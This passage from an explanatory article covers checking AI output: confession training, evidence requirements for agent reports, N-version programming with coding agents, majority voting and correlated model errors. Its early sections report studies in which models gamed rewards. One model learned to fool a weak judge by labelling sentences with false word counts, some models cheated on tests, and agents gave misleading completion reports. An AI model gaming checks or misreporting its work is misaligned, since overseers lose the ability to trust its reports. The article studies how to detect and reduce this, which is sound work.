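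Training can teach a model to stop reporting errors that it can still detect, as Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show with small models. In one of their tasks, the model sees a program and either calls it correct, which earns a reward b without any check, or calls it buggy and gives an input on which it fails. The second answer earns r, but only if the program really does fail on that input. If the model's examples work with probability p, calling a faulty program buggy earns pr on average, while calling it correct earns b for certain. Training therefore favours the honest answer roughly when

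pr > b

Before this training, one model's examples worked 73.5% of the time. If the reward for both answers were 1, the honest answer would average 0.735 and the false one 1, so the model would learn to approve faulty programs. Raising r fixes this, but raising it too far causes the opposite error. When pr was three times b, both code models in the study labeled about half of the correct programs as buggy.

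Bottman and Oblomkov also ran a logic task with the same reward structure. After training led a model to give the false answer, a simple classifier could still read the true one from the model's internal activity, so the model still represented the true answer even though it no longer gave it.

### Training an agent to check its own attempts

Luo and colleagues used examples of good checking to train agents to get better at noticing and repairing mistakes. The agent being trained (the student) first produces a complete solution on its own. A stronger model then takes over, with instructions to check the solution, repair it and check again. The researchers keep only the runs that end in a correct result, delete the instructions, and train the student to imitate the stronger model's part.

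The method raised the share of TerminalBench tasks solved by three Qwen models from 27% to 36%, from 46% to 63% and from 38% to 50%. Imitating the stronger model's runs from start to finish helped less, raising the shares to 28%, 55% and 45%. It also lowered the smallest model's score on a different programming benchmark from 62% to 36%, while the new method lowered it only to 60%.

The likely reason is that a model learns little from corrections of mistakes it doesn't make, which is how Kumar and colleagues explained their failed attempts to train self-correction. When Luo and colleagues used the stronger model's first solutions instead of the student's, the smallest model solved 29% of tasks instead of 33%.

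Slightly more than half of the overall improvement came after the first complete solution, and the rest came from better first solutions. Luo and colleagues don't report how much of the later improvement came from better detection and how much from better repair. The method needs a stronger model and an automatic test of the final result, so it would be hard to apply to the strongest models or to work that no program can score.

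### Rewarding admissions

Better checking does not help when an agent finds an error but leaves it out of its report. To address this, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) proposes a second output, called a confession, in which the model lists what its answer should have achieved and where it fell short. A separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats on a test can keep the reward for passing and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

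The scoring model could be fooled too, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that lying in a confession would usually earn less reward than honesty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so cheating has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a lie might again succeed half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated, and the scoring model can easily confirm it. If admitting it is rewarded more than half the time, honesty is the better strategy. In Bottman and Oblomkov's terms, p is high for an admission, and a false answer is no longer certain to be rewarded.

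In one test, OpenAI trained a model to write letters with exact sentence lengths, using a weak model as the judge. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The same judge scored its confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, and the model admitted the wrong counts nearly every time.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 trained this way broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. As worded, that is a share of all answers, so if half of them broke an instruction, the model would have failed to confess about 9% of the breaches. Most of the missed confessions came when the model was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake, so the method does little for errors the model doesn't notice. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly about the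 faults it is asked about without mentioning others.

Rewarding models for admitting failure in one setting may not make their reports honest in another. Smyth and colleagues note that after its o3 model made false claims, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. Those reviews were long but possible, so the models may have learnt to admit when a task is impossible, but not when they have stopped early.

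### Requiring evidence for each claim

A reader who can see the evidence for a claim doesn't need to know whether the agent overlooked an error or left it out of its report. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends that an agent's report only mark a result as ready for checking, and that something outside the agent confirm the result before the job is marked complete. In one set of trials Jarmak describes, a model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks.

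Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent claiming success should state which version it tested, the test conditions, the supporting record and anything still unchecked. They also built a detector that compares a report's claims with the record of the work. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims in their sample, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. The same underlying model found 60% when simply asked to look for such claims. They warn against using an imperfect detector as a training reward, because agents may learn to write false claims that it misses.

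Under Yang and colleagues' proposal, the agent with the plugin would have reported a 19-millisecond start with a stand-in and said that nobody had yet tried the real software. The plugin would still have hung, because this kind of evidence doesn't improve the work itself, but the user would have known to test the plugin before relying on it.

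## Building the same program several times and taking a vote

A user who doesn't want to rely on one agent's program could have several agents write it separately, run every version on each input, and take the majority answer. Chen and Avizienis proposed this method, called N-version programming, in 1978 for teams of human programmers.

Suppose there are three versions, each fails with probability p, and they fail independently. The vote is wrong if exactly two versions fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three fail, which has probability p³. Adding these gives

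chance that the vote is wrong = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.01 this is about 0.0003, so the vote is wrong about once in 3,400 runs, while a single version is wrong once in 100. Five versions would bring it down to about once in 100,000. (If p is above one half, the vote is wrong more often than a single version.)

The idea is older than N-version programming. In work published in 1956, John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by making several copies of each part and passing on the majority's output. His calculation allowed for failures in the part that takes the vote. If that part gives the wrong output with probability e, the result is wrong with probability

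e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

With e = 0.001 and p = 0.01, that comes to 0.0013. Most of it comes from the voter's own failures, which limit how reliable the whole system can be.

Engineers have long used this kind of redundancy in hardware, where it works because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same conclusion doesn't follow for software. Programs don't wear out, and three copies of a program that computes n + n instead of n × n will all return 10 for an input of 5. N-version programming therefore needs programs written by different people, in the hope that they contain different faults.

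By the mid-1980s some engineers were relying on that hope. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions the Airbus A310, where two programs together controlled the wing flaps, which disconnected if the programs disagreed for long enough. A Swedish railway system around Gothenburg switched its signals to red if its two programs gave different results. Someone also suggested that, with voting, buyers could get their software by mail order from hobbyists.

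### Why separately written programs fail together

Programmers who never speak to each other can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this into a formula. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write from one specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. A hard input has a high θ. If two programmers work separately, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

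chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ

where p, the average of θ, is the failure rate of a typical single program. Independence would give p² alone. The two agree only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

They compare it to tossing coins. Suppose two coins each come up tails 40% of the time in one set of conditions and 60% in another, and both are tossed in the same conditions, chosen at random. Each coin comes up tails half the time overall. But both come up tails 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected if the results were independent, even though neither coin affects the other.

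The effect can be much larger. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, half of all programs fail on each hard input, and no program fails on any other input. A single program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two programs fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.25% of all inputs. That is a hundred times the rate expected if their failures were independent, which is 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%.

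A vote of three does no better than a single program here. On a hard input θ is 0.5, and the vote's chance of failing is 3 × 0.5² − 2 × 0.5³, which is also 0.5, so both fail on 0.5% of inputs. If 60% of programs failed on the hard inputs, a vote of three would fail on about 65% of them, and adding more versions would push this towards 100%. Voting reduces failures only on inputs that fewer than half of programmers get wrong, and it increases them when more than half do.

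Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, the share of programs that fail on a given input, so they used invented values. In one case they thought realistic, a typical program failed twice in 10,000 runs and no input made more than a tenth of the programs fail. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with five if failures were assumed to be independent. In another case, seven versions worked best, because most programs failed on certain inputs and adding more versions made the vote more likely to be wrong on them.

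In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the formula to programs written by two different methods, A and B, each with its own hard inputs:

chance that both fail = (failure rate of A) × (failure rate of B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if programs built by the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. It is negative if, for example, method A's programs fail only on one set of inputs and method B's only on a separate set. Programs built by different methods then never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. So in theory, using two methods with different weaknesses could avoid the problem, if someone can find them.

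### Twenty-seven programmers

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program in an imaginary anti-missile system. The program takes up to 100 radar points and checks 15 conditions, such as whether three points in a row lie too far apart to fit in a circle of a given size. It uses the results and some further settings to work out whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote their programs separately in Pascal, and each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a shared set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

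The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and checked the outputs against an oracle, a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from the oracle's.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post comparing this experiment with a recent one. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

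Programs written at different universities could still fail on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed on all of those inputs. If their failures were independent, we would expect two programs with these failure rates to fail together less than once in a million tests.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. They suggest that testing may remove one-off slips and leave behind the mistakes that many people make. They concluded that anyone who assumes the versions fail independently will overestimate how reliable the combined system is. They cautioned that this conclusion holds for one small program and doesn't mean that N-version programming never works.

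### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

Having 27 agents write the same program costs much less than hiring 27 programmers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. Five coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode) ran 23 models between them, and each combination tried to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Most of the others never produced a program or crashed at once.

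On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

That is 3.7 times the number expected, compared with about ten times in 1986. The lower ratio is weak evidence that agents' failures are closer to independent, because an input on which two programs fail counts the same as one on which twenty do. Ron and colleagues also report that 121 pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs. For the 21 programs with failures to produce that number, 16 must have failed identically, which makes 120 pairs, and two of the others must have matched each other. The counts by language imply that four of the 16 were in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust. The 1986 programs included no group of identical failures close to this size.

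Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible votes among three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote, and 68% of the votes never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful.

The average hides what the vote did and didn't fix. The published figures fit almost exactly if 18 programs, the 16 and two others, all failed on the same 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 5,406 contain at least two of those 18, and each of these trios gets all 419 inputs wrong. Then

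5,406 × 419 / 17,296 ≈ 131

which is the average they measured. A single program picked at random has an 18 in 48 chance of being one of the 18, so it fails on these inputs 157 times on average. Voting reduced that only from 157 to 131. The other 230 failures of the average single program almost completely disappeared, and about nine tenths of those came from the one very bad program.

So voting removed nearly all the unshared failures and about a sixth of the shared ones. A vote among five programs from the same pool would still get the 419 inputs wrong 27% of the time, compared with 31% for a vote among three.

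The agents' programs also failed less often than the students', which averaged about 702 failures per million. The comparison isn't fair, because the two experiments drew their radar points differently. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) describes the 1986 points as having coordinates between −40 and 40, with some values more likely than others, while the 2026 points were spread evenly between −100 and 100. The Shape of Code blog post *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) reports that when some of the agents' programs were rerun with more tightly clustered points, failure rates rose by up to 3.9 times, though they fell for one Python program.

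### The wrong circle

Most of the agents' failures came from two of the 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Checking this requires finding the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the programs instead used the circle that passes through all three.

The smallest circle containing three points is often the circle that passes through all three, but not if the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13. If the specification allows a radius of 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circle through all three will find that they don't.

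The fault rarely shows because condition 9 is met if any suitable set of three points doesn't fit. A wrong answer for one set makes no difference when another set really doesn't fit. That helps explain how the fault got through the 200 tests. A program that fails 419 times in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and even the worst program had about a 12% chance of passing.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle part is hard rather than ambiguous, since it clearly asks whether the points can lie "within or on" a circle of the given radius. The agents seem to have used a familiar formula that answers a slightly different question. The paper's example is from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but programs from other companies' models had the same fault. Codex, running OpenAI's models, was the exception, with no failures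 of any kind in its 11 accepted programs.

### Whether people went wrong in the same places

Both experiments used the same specification, so they allow an unusually direct test of whether people and AI systems make the same mistakes. The 1986 paper describes two faults that several programmers shared, and neither is the circle fault.

One was about comparing angles. The specification required programmers to compare numbers to six significant digits, using a function supplied with it. Four of the 27 compared the cosines of the angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference with exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes near 180 degrees, so 179.95 degrees and 180 degrees have the same cosine to six digits and the program treats them as equal.

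The other mistake involved three points in a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction, at an angle of 0 degrees, or in opposite directions, at 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

Some agents had trouble with angles too. Programs from Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle on the other side. This is equally valid in exact arithmetic, but the programs got extremely close comparisons wrong after rounding. People and agents both had trouble with angles and limited precision, but they made different mistakes there. Ron and colleagues don't match the agents' faults one by one with those of 1986, and neither paper reports whether any of the 27 students used the wrong circle.

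Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures of the 27 programs to their faults. Some programmers had made equivalent errors, but apparently unrelated errors also led to failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases cause trouble in several parts of the problem. A person's version might therefore fail together with an agent's even if the two contain different faults. Nobody has yet run the 1986 and 2026 programs on the same inputs and counted the shared failures, which would be the obvious next step if the old programs still exist.

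### Votes on 224 problems

Results from a single specification may not be typical. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. They counted a program or a vote as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test.

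Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with votes of three and 0.91 with votes of five. To judge whether that is a lot, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how reliable each vote would have been if its members had failed independently, and took the ratio

effectiveness = (gain from voting) / (gain that independence would give)

It came to 0.43 for votes of three and 0.44 for votes of five. Independent failures would have taken reliability to somewhere around 0.95.

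| Members of a vote of three | All the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Asking one model for the program several times is the easiest way to get several versions, but also the least effective. With five versions from the same model, effectiveness fell to 0.24.

The calculation for independent programs treats all the tests of a problem as equally hard. They aren't, so part of the shortfall comes from the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Nogueira and colleagues partly allowed for this by analysing ordinary and extreme inputs separately. They found that programs shared more failures than expected by chance on both, especially on the extreme inputs.

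They also read about 650 of the partly correct programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. The task was to work out which values on a grid were connected, and these programs relied on totals such as the grid's size instead of how the values were arranged.

The choice of problems affects these numbers. Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that most programs solved or that most failed, since neither kind would show much about shared failures. They also left out the largest models, partly because of the cost. The strongest models they tested shared fewer failures with other models, but repeated attempts by the same model still failed together.

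### What makes failures overlap less

Using different models helps the most, but the result depends on which models are combined. The best pair in the study by Nogueira and colleagues, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. One pair of weak models did worse with a vote of five than without any vote.

Changing the programming language helped less, and it did not prevent the circle fault, which appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust. The mistake was in the geometry, which is the same in every language. Changing the prompt helped least, even though one of the three prompt styles asked for unconventional solutions.

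A more specific request might do better. The instructions could tell one agent to use a formula for the circle, and another to search step by step for the centre that keeps the farthest point as close as possible. The search would be very unlikely to end up with the wrong circle, because it looks for the smallest one directly. Littlewood and Miller had this sort of difference in method in mind. But whoever writes the instructions has to guess where mistakes will occur.

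Clarifying the specification helps with a different kind of shared fault. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which also used 20 versions, found seven faults that several programs shared. Ordinary testing would have caught most of them. Only two were difficult to find, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. Using separate teams doesn't protect against an ambiguity if they all resolve it the same wrong way.

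More testing makes each version better but can make the versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. If every version goes through the same tests, the remaining faults are the ones those tests can't find, and they may well be the same in each version.

Ammann and Knight tried varying the inputs instead of the program, as Knight's 1987 report describes. They reran a single program from the 1986 experiment after moving each radar point a tiny distance in a random direction. Since radar is imprecise, the altered points are just as valid. If the first input fell in a small region where the program fails, the altered one may fall outside it.

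How well this worked depended on the fault. They mapped slices of two such regions, and one slice was billions of times larger than the other. The method suits faults, such as comparing cosines, that only matter in borderline cases. It wouldn't help much with the circle, because moving the point (5, 1) up by 0.01 only changes the radius of the wrong circle from 13 to about 12.9, and the program would still conclude that the points don't fit within a radius of 6.

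### Whether voting pays without independence

Voting can be worthwhile even when the versions' failures aren't independent. Hatton argued in 1997 that several versions could beat one good version even with the overlap in failures that Knight and Leveson had found. Popov and Strigini, in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, call that argument tentative because it extrapolates from one experiment. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) says voting brings some improvement, but too little to justify the cost compared with other ways of tolerating faults.

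Developers can now get three versions of a program by running three agents instead of paying three teams. The remaining objection is that they could spend the same effort on finding the best single version. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, no mixture of models beat the best model on its own. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, and the strongest pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97.

That comparison assumes the developer knows which model is best for the job. In the 2026 repetition of the 1986 experiment, all 48 programs had passed their 200 tests, so a developer with no further tests couldn't have distinguished the 27 that never failed from the one that failed 10,469 times. The worst possible combination of three programs, voting together, failed 419 times. Voting is a reasonable way to protect against picking a bad program, but it offers little protection against a fault that more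 than a third of the programs share.

The same versions are more useful if people investigate disagreements instead of just accepting the majority answer. On the 419 troublesome inputs, two programs with the shared fault outvote a correct one, but the three still disagree. Of all the trios that include at least one program with the fault, 94% would disagree on these inputs, and in the other 6% all three programs are wrong together. A developer who ran three versions side by side before release would need about 2,400 random inputs, on average, to hit one of the 419. Someone would have to work out the right answer only when the versions disagreed, and a sketch of three points and a circle would be enough to do it.

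## Using agreement between models, or between repeated answers, as a check

People mostly ask language models for answers or judgements rather than programs, and the easiest way to check one is to ask again. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may reason differently each time. Sound reasoning should lead to the same answer each time, but mistakes can lead to many different answers. If so, the most common answer is probably correct.

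Researchers call this method self-consistency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives an early result on GSM8K, the school maths problems that many of the self-correction studies used. Taking the most common of 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The model doesn't have to be right more than half the time for this to work. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% over many wrong answers, the right answer is still the most common.

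### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. With enough votes, the wrong answer is almost certain to win, so voting is less accurate than taking a single answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that, as the number of votes grows, accuracy on a set of questions approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

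Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting makes a correct answer less likely. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond at least 64 times. Compared with a single answer, voting among 64 answers lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because accuracy on a few questions rose by as much as 70 percentage points. The questions have four options, so both models were not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A stronger model's most common answer would be wrong on fewer questions.

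People also trust an answer more when a model keeps repeating it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often but was about as accurate. The participants wrote their own prompts, which adds noise, but Ding found the same pattern in a small rerun with one fixed prompt.

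Those models don't reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical in all ten comparisons. On one set of maths problems, that chance rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. But the share of problems on which the model was right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors on those maths problems with or without reasoning. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset.

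### A million steps without an error

Voting is more likely to work when each question is so small that the model nearly always gets it right. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach to get a language model through the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, that takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right has a 37% chance of making 100 moves without an error, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of making 1,000.

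In their system, each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt gives the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, and the model returns a move and the resulting position. The software repeats the call until one reply has appeared k more times than any other, then starts the next step from the position in that reply.

Let p be the chance that a vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes are for the same answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as the swapped one. Every winning sequence has a partner like this, which gives

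chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the odds in favour of the right answer are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. Roughly one step in a million goes wrong, so a run of a million steps finishes without an error about a third of the time. With k = 4, the odds are about 96 million to 1, and the same run succeeds about 99% of the time. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which makes very long tasks practical.

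Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, whose error rate was roughly one in a thousand, with k = 3. It made every move correctly.

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step and that wrong votes are independent. A single step that violates either assumption could make the whole run fail. For example, at a step where p is only 0.4, the right answer wins the vote 23% of the time with k = 3, and less often with a larger k.

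To test the assumption, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. But this result is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 double errors per 10,000 steps, or about 300 in the full puzzle.

They also tried to make shared errors rarer by discarding any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because they suspected that the model's reasoning had already gone wrong in such replies. During the full run, they counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would be one or two such steps. There were many more when the software kept long replies and repaired bad formatting, and discarding those replies reduced the number.

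One step still needed 18 votes. The disks on each peg were listed from bottom to top, but in some replies the model read the list from the wrong end and took disk 14 for the top disk instead of disk 2. The two wrong replies printed in the paper give the same move but different resulting positions, so the software counted them as separate answers, which helped the right one win.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because every step has one right answer in a fixed format and the prompt supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues say their result concerns carrying out a plan, not finding one. By contrast, few people could divide the review of a long contract into steps like these, and two good summaries of a clause would rarely match word for word.

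### Two models and one false claim

A model's repeated answers can all share its misconceptions, so many developers use a second model to check them. The risk is *false agreement*, in which both models accept the same false claim and nobody looks any further. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often this happens.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept. If their errors were independent, both would accept a share p₁p₂. The covariance of the errors is the gap between the true share and p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which for a yes-or-no outcome are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

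false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 0.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, both will be wrong about 2.5% of the time (0.005 + 0.3 × 0.065), or five times as often. This rate can't exceed 5%, the error rate of the better model, and it reaches that limit when ρ is only about 0.69.

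If the better model is the checker, it rejects 95% of random false claims but accepts about a quarter of the false claims that the first model accepts. A developer who tests the checker on random false claims will therefore overestimate how many of the first model's mistakes it will catch.

### How many errors models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the first, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

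Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Part of the reason may be that strong models mostly fail on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Either way, someone who picks the two best models available may get two that make the same mistakes.

Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, models weaker than the judge scored too high, especially those from the judge's own company. The judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it has made the same mistake. Models better than the judge lost marks on questions the judge got wrong. Panickssery and colleagues had reported in 2024 that models acting as judges rate their own text more highly. Familiar style may explain some of that, but shared mistakes are enough to make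 a judge score related models too high.

The usual remedy is to use a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 open models from five families judge the same true and false claims. For this comparison, they read each model's verdict from its internal activity, using two kinds of simple classifier. With the first kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

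The rise came from two models that were less accurate than average. Each was the only model in its family, so it could appear only in mixed pairs. Without these two models, false agreement for the second classifier was 8.4% in both groups.

The formula shows why the drop in correlation had so little effect. Suppose two models each accept 21% of false claims, which is close to the error rates of the first classifier. Pairing models from different families, which lowers ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, reduces false agreement from 10.4% to 8.7%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 18% reduces it about as much, to 8.6%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn more by testing the actual pair than by checking who made the models.

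These figures come from classifiers. Written answers did worse, with false agreement of 13.3% against 9.1% for the first classifier when the two gave "true" equally often. Nearly all of that gap came from the lower accuracy of the written answers, since the classifiers' errors were at least as correlated.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. If every model in a group gets a question wrong, neither a vote among them nor software that chooses which model to ask can get it right. If β is the share of questions on which all of them fail, accuracy can't exceed 1 − β.

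*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 17 of 330 competition maths questions, so β was 5.2%, and choosing among their answers could give at most 94.8% accuracy. With only 17 such questions, the true β could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on the same five.

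On multiple-choice GPQA questions, β, the share of questions that every model got wrong, was close to zero. But when Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. Luck probably accounts for much of the difference. If dozens of models guess among four options, at least one will nearly always be right. This raises the best score that could be reached by choosing among the models' answers, but it doesn't help a vote pick the right one.

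Correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to determine β. Suppose three models each fail on half the questions, and each pair fails together on a quarter, as it would if the two models were independent. Those rates are compatible with at least three different rates of all three failing together. If all three models are independent, they all fail on an eighth of the questions. If the number of models that fail is always odd (one or three, with each combination equally likely), they all fail on a quarter. If the number is always even (none or two, again with each combination equally likely), they never all fail.

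A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in the group. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and found that, on a hard set of questions, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member. Two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions, and their majority vote also scored lower than the best single model (0.843, against 0.905 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, a figure that is too high if it includes questions that only one model missed. Of the five questions that every model missed, one was ambiguous and another asked about a document that the models weren't given,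 so a small β may partly reflect bad questions.

The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average model scored only 0.746. As with the separately written programs that fail on the same inputs, voting protected against picking a bad one but didn't do as well as the best one.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Measuring false agreement or β requires an answer key, and people often use a second model because they don't have a key. Some errors can be detected without one. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake, even if we don't know which claim is false. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. Like the rule that no square is negative, this check can prove an answer wrong without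 supplying the right one.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and on 10 of them both accept the false claim. On 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the check catches the contradiction. On the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model is wrong but consistent, so the check can't distinguish its answer from a correct one. The true rate of false agreement is 10%, but the check can guarantee only that it is at least 6%.

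The check finds some kinds of mistake more often than others. When the models' written verdicts were taken at face value, it exposed 71–98% of false agreements, largely because the models answered yes too readily. After correction for this bias, it exposed 30–78%. For the classifiers, it exposed only 5–39% on three of the four datasets, because they had been trained on both halves of each pair and so seldom gave contradictory answers. Training a model to be consistent would therefore make it pass the check more often without necessarily making it more accurate. The check also requires the claims in each pair to contradict each other. If a carelessly written pair contains two true claims, a model is right to accept both.

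### When a second model is worth having

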